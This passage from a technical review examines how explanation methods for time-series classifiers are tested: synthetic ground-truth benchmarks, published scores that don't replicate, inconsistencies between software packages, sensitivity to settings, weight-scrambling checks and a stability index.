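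If a map overlaps heavily with the planted pattern but removing the inputs it highlights has little effect on the classifier's output, the classifier may ignore the pattern, other inputs may carry the same information, or the replacement values may have failed to hide the pattern. Low overlap with a large effect suggests that the classifier relies on a small part of the pattern or on a shortcut outside it, or that it reacts to the replacement values. In both cases, the next step is to examine the classifier before concluding that the map is wrong.

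### Two tools from 2026

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package for building planted-pattern tests, which most research groups had been programming from scratch. The user chooses the background (such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal wave), the pattern, its length and position, and the signals that contain it. The package adds the pattern to the background and records where the pattern was planted. It comes without benchmark results, so it does not yet show which explanation method is best.

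The overlap between an importance map and a planted pattern can be measured in several ways, and the choice matters if the classifier may use only part of the pattern. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that lies inside the pattern. The pointing game checks only whether the single highest score lies inside. If the classifier relies on a tenth of the pattern, a map that marks only that tenth can score perfectly on both measures, but it will score lower on any measure that includes recall.

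Baer warns that classifiers may exploit accidental differences between classes, such as in their overall statistics. The level-shift data has such a difference in its background levels. The package can also standardise each series, as its introductory example does, so users can create the same kind of difference without noticing.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer key from the classifier itself. They start with artificial drawings of birds composed of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They trace each bird's outline and record its distance from the bird's centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 values. To measure a wing's importance, they redraw the bird without the wing, convert the new outline into a series and run the classifier again:

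importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without the part

The classifier's training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered series resemble data it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63. This would be a serious problem with an ordinary planted pattern, but not here, because the answer key describes what the classifier does, whether or not it is correct.

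One comparison of five methods used a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. RISE, the random-masking method, scored highest at 0.522, followed by LIME at 0.442. Two versions of T-SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for stretches of time, scored 0.424 and 0.386. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated every time step as a separate feature. The comparison did not include methods that fit or train a mask.

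The key has weaknesses too. It is built by removing one part at a time, so it rates redundant parts as unimportant. It also spreads a part's importance evenly over all its time steps, which still assumes that the classifier uses the whole part. If the classifier needs only half of the wing's outline, a map that highlights exactly that half scores 0.5, slightly less than RISE scores.

Part of the measured effect may also come from converting the outline to a series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that each time step refers to the same place on the bird before and after the removal. But an outline without a wing usually has a different number of points, which shifts everything after the wing in the series.

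### Checking what the classifier uses

Overlap scores don't use one advantage of synthetic data. Because each series is the sum of a background and a pattern, researchers can change the pattern without changing the background. They know what the series would have looked like without the pattern, so they don't have to guess a replacement value.

For the level-shift data, four changes would separate three possible classifiers:

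| Change to the series | Uses the whole shift | Uses only the edges | Uses the background level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a long shift for a short one and standardise again | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |
| Move the shift to another time | No change | No change | No change |
| Replace the sharp edges with gradual slopes | Little change | Prediction changes | Little change |
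| Keep the shift, but give the background the other class's level | Little change | Little change | Prediction changes |

The first two changes are the obvious checks, and all three classifiers pass them. Only the last two changes show which part of the series the classifier relies on. The classifier's training data has no gradual slopes, so it helps to add some, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with missing parts.

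A simpler check, training a small model on summary statistics alone, such as the average and spread of the values outside the pattern, can catch many shortcuts before the explanation is tested. If this model predicts the class better than chance, the data contain a leak and the generator needs fixing.

Once the classifier has passed, researchers can shorten the pattern step by step until the prediction changes, then use the last version that kept the original prediction as the answer key. If several parts of the pattern are each sufficient, a map should get a full score for finding any of them. Overlap with this key tests faithfulness because the key describes the classifier and not just the data. Researchers have to make a new key for every network, since ResNet and InceptionTime may solve the same task in different ways.

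## Testing whether an explanation repeats and depends on the model

One can find some faults in an explanation without knowing the correct explanation or running a removal test. The map should stay much the same when one reruns the explainer or slightly changes its settings, but it should change if one alters the classifier so that it works differently.

The easiest check is to run the explainer several times on one patient and compare the top tenth of the readings from each run. In the hospital record, the top tenth is 149 readings, and two unrelated selections of that size would share about 15 by chance. Random-mask explanations differ between runs because of sampling error, and ExtrMask explanations differ because the replacement network starts from random weights. Dynamask always starts with every mask value at 0.5, so a second run on the same classifier should return almost the same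 mask, which makes agreement between its runs weak evidence for the explanation.

### Published scores that don't repeat

Several teams have run the same methods on the hidden-state benchmark, in which a hidden state determines which of three signals sets the label. Each cell gives AUP, then AUR:

| | Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021 | Enguehard, 2023 | *TIMING*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.51 |
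| ExtrMask | | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 0.78 | 0.92, 0.45 | |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57, 0.20 | 0.92, 0.45 | 0.93, 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.44 | 0.94, 0.33 |
| FIT | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.55 | 0.48, 0.61 |

DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. Dynamask had by far the highest AUP in 2021 but the lowest in 2025.

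The 2021 and 2025 values for Dynamask's AUP differ by 0.54, far more than their error margins of 0.01 and 0.003. Five runs of one program share its settings and mistakes, so the error margin doesn't measure the effect of either.

The differences more likely come from how each team ran or scored the explainers than from the data. *TIMING* describes the same signal averages, transition table and split of 800 training and 200 test series as Crabbé and van der Schaar, and all three teams explained a one-layer recurrent network. FIT's scores also barely changed.

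For Dynamask, the scores themselves contain a clue. One third of the inputs count as relevant, so a nearly binary mask keeps roughly this share of the input:

share kept = AUR / (3 × AUP)

This gives 27 percent for the 2021 masks, 36 percent for Enguehard's and 50 percent for those of 2025. Crabbé and van der Schaar searched only areas from 15 to 35 percent, so the 2025 masks either had different settings or never reached their target. An AUP of 0.34 is also no better than chance. A mask that stayed at its starting value of 0.5 everywhere would have a precision of one third and an AUR of 0.5, close to the scores *TIMING* reports. The search may have failed, and if so, the score is little evidence of how well Dynamask performs when it works.

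ExtrMask's AUR of 0.01 means that its masks gave the relevant inputs an average value of about 0.01, so they were nearly empty. The 2024 ContraLSP paper had reproduced Enguehard's result almost exactly, but the score it reported for Dynamask was again close to chance.

Enguehard attributes some of the differences to errors in the original Dynamask code, but identifies them only as reports 4, 8 and 9 on the code's public issue page. These errors can't have affected Dynamask alone, because the AUP of integrated gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.92.

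The way a program handles negative scores could explain that rise. Integrated gradients gives negative scores to inputs that count against the prediction. If the scores run from −0.6 to 0.4 and a program rescales them to between 0 and 1, an input with no effect ends up at 0.6 and looks important. If the program takes absolute values first, that input stays at 0. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that integrated gradients gave 87 percent of inputs a rescaled score above 0.5 and concluded that it selects too many inputs, but rescaling signed scores could produce the same result.

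DeepLIFT's 2021 score fits this explanation. Reversing every sign in a map before rescaling turns an AUR of 0.78 into 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, close to DeepLIFT's 0.20. In Enguehard's test, the two methods scored almost the same. This is an inference from the published numbers, and confirming it would require the original maps.

A score based only on ranking, such as AUPRC, would have been less misleading. The 2021 paper reports an AUPRC of 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients, a much smaller gap than in AUP.

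### One method in two packages

The same method with the same settings can give different maps in different software. Peter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise right bundle branch block, then explained 443 test recordings with integrated gradients in two packages, TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, using a reference of zero and 50 steps in both. The average rank correlation between the two maps was −0.14, and no recording reached 0.5. The maps shared about 41 percent of their top-ranked 5 percent of inputs, a Jaccard overlap (shared inputs divided by all inputs in either set) of 0.26.

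Peter and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the signs of the scores are again a possible one. If one package ranked inputs by signed score and the other by absolute value, and the scores were symmetric around zero, the rank correlation would be 0 and the Jaccard overlap 0.33.

In the published example, only the SIGN-XAI-2 map highlights the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists look for in lead V1. This makes the map more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Integrated gradients allows a better test, because its scores should add up to the model's output for the real input minus its output for the reference. If the sum is far off, the program has a fault, uses too few steps or has changed the scores afterwards.

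Four other methods, including occlusion and plain gradients, gave identical maps in different packages. Disagreement between packages may therefore be uncommon, but five methods are too few to tell.

### Changing the settings

ExtrMask has one penalty for keeping readings and another for replacement values far from zero. Enguehard varied both on the hidden-state benchmark:

| Weight on kept readings | AUP, AUR with replacement weight 1 | AUP, AUR with replacement weight 10 |
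|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.63, 0.83 | 0.65, 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.30, 0.16 | 0.99, 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.35, 0.18 | 0.41, 0.19 |

If the penalty for keeping readings has a small weight, the mask keeps irrelevant ones. At a weight of 100, the maps are close to chance, because hiding readings then matters more than preserving the prediction.

The result at 10 depends on the replacement weight. Keeping a reading adds a penalty of 10, while copying it into the replacement adds a penalty equal to its size times the replacement weight. With a replacement weight of 1, copying gives the lower penalty for every reading smaller than 10, which in standardised data is practically all of them. Raising the replacement weight to 10 limits this to readings smaller than 1. The mask then keeps few readings, but nearly all of them are relevant.

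The usual setting of 1 and 1 works well here, but AUR falls from 0.75 to 0.16 somewhere between 1 and 10, and the table doesn't show how close to 1 the fall begins. A program can also change the balance between prediction error and penalties without changing the printed weights. Averaging the error over the benchmark's 200 time steps instead of summing it makes the penalties 200 times heavier relative to the error. Something like this could have emptied ExtrMask's masks in the 2025 test, although nothing published confirms it.

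TIMING is much less sensitive to its settings. Across 12 combinations of segment number and length, its CPD on the hospital data ranged from 0.345 to 0.366 when zeros replaced the removed values. But plain integrated gradients scored 0.342, so TIMING's advantage almost disappears with the worst settings.

Users cannot compute the AUP on real data, but they can also fit the mask at half and double the chosen weight and trust only the readings that all three masks select. If the share of readings selected changes sharply between neighbouring weights, the map reflects the weight at least as much as the classifier.

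### Scrambling the model's weights

A map can be perfectly repeatable because it doesn't depend on the classifier. For example, a program that always highlights the largest values would return the same map for a given series every time. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check for this for image classifiers. The check erases what a trained network learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, then computes the map for the same input again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

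Crabbé and van der Schaar left such checks for time series to future work. For an existing method, the check would go as follows:

1. Explain a sample of inputs with the trained network.
2. Scramble the weights of the last layer, then of the last two, and so on, and compute new maps each time.
3. Compare each new map with the original by rank correlation and by overlap of the top-ranked inputs.
4. Compare the original maps of different patients in the same way, to see how similar unrelated maps are.

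The last step matters because maps can resemble each other for harmless reasons. Integrated gradients multiplies each value by an average gradient, so large values tend to rank high in any network:

| Input value | Gradient, trained | Score, trained | Gradient, scrambled | Score, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

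Both maps rank the inputs in the same order by absolute size, although the first two gradients have changed sign. Comparing signed scores would reveal the change. Masks have a similar bias, because replacing a value with one close to it has little effect on any network's output. Dynamask's area term also forces it to mark a tenth of the readings, even if none of them affects the scrambled network's output.

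A trained explainer such as TimeX++ must be retrained for the scrambled network, because the old explainer would return the same map. A similar check is the heartbeat test, in which TimeX++ scored almost as well without the classifier's predictions.

Scrambling the model's weights requires access to them, which a hospital that only queries an online service doesn't have. If the map was made with random masks, the hospital can instead shuffle the recorded scores among the masks and recompute the map, which needs no extra model runs. The shuffled map contains only noise because the scores no longer belong to the masks that produced them. Repeating the shuffle 100 times gives the range of importance each reading could reach by chance.

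Passing any of these checks shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it highlights the readings the model relies on most. A method that highlighted the readings the network uses least would also produce different maps when the weights changed.

### An index of stability over time

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of indices that measure how much explanations drift under small changes. The version for time series compares the explanations at neighbouring time steps:

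index = 1 / (1 + average distance between consecutive explanations)

If the distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.2 and the index is 0.83. A value of 1 means that the explanation never changes. The index depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would raise it to 0.98 here, so maps from different methods need a common scale before they are compared.

A constant map, which gives the same scores to every input, has a perfect index of 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how useful each explanation was by training a linear model on the features it ranked highest:

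| Explanation | Index | Variance explained by the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 87% |
| Same scores for every input | 1.00 | 0% |

They conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient. However, a faithful map need not be stable over time. In the hidden-state benchmark, the decisive signal changes whenever the state does, which happens at 18 percent of time steps (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) if the printed transition table is accurate. If the network follows the rule exactly, and a perfect map gives 1 to the decisive signal and 0 to the others, each change moves the map by a distance of √2. The index is then 1 / (1 + 0.18 × 1.41), or about 0.80. A map that always highlights signal 3 would score 1, even though it would be wrong a tenth of the time.

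The index also failed to identify random explanations. On Norwegian electricity data, it was 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.99 for random maps, and random maps also drifted less over time on brain recordings and activity data. Maps drawn afresh at every step should differ a great deal, so the measurement evidently missed these differences. The published drift value for SHAP on the activity data is −0.29, but an average distance cannot be negative. The comparison did not include fitted or trained masks.

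Another index in the family compares explanations from successive versions of a model. A large drift can come from a change in the model rather than a flaw in the explainer. If one version relies on the heart rate and the next on the pulse, both may predict equally well, but faithful maps of them should differ. One can check for this by hiding each signal in turn and seeing whether the two versions respond differently.

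### What the available software can check

Peter and colleagues started with 589 code repositories and found six packages that met their criteria and supported time series. Together, the packages contain 52 evaluation measures, 44 of which work with time series. Only two, Dynamask's mask information and mask entropy, were designed for time series, and neither involves the classifier.

Most of the checks exist somewhere, but not in one place:

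| Check | Package | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under small input changes | Quantus, time_interpret | Maximum sensitivity, Lipschitz estimates |
| Removing and keeping inputs | time_interpret | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
| Overlap with planted patterns | time_interpret | AUP, AUR, AUPRC |
| Scrambling the model's weights | Quantus | Three versions of the test |

Of the six packages, only time_interpret includes Dynamask and ExtrMask, and only Quantus includes the tests with scrambled weights. Anyone who wants to apply those tests to fitted masks has to connect the two packages or write the tests from scratch. Quantus and time_interpret each have a measure called sufficiency, but these are different measures from different papers.

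### What to record

A result is repeatable only if others can reconstruct the steps between the data and the score. For a benchmark like the hidden-state data, researchers should publish:

- the program that generated the data, its random seed and the definition of a relevant input
- the trained classifier's weights and its accuracy
- the name and exact version of each explanation package, with any corrections made to it
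- every setting, including penalty weights, mask areas, number of steps and replacement values, and whether the program adds up or averages the prediction error
- the treatment of signs, the rescaling of maps and the formula for each score
- the share of inputs each mask keeps and the prediction error that remains, which would expose empty masks and failed searches
- the spread over repeated runs of the explainer and, separately, over newly trained classifiers

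The maps take up little space and are also worth publishing. With the 2021 maps, anyone could recompute the AUP from the absolute values of the integrated gradients and check whether signs explain the jump from 0.56 to 0.92.
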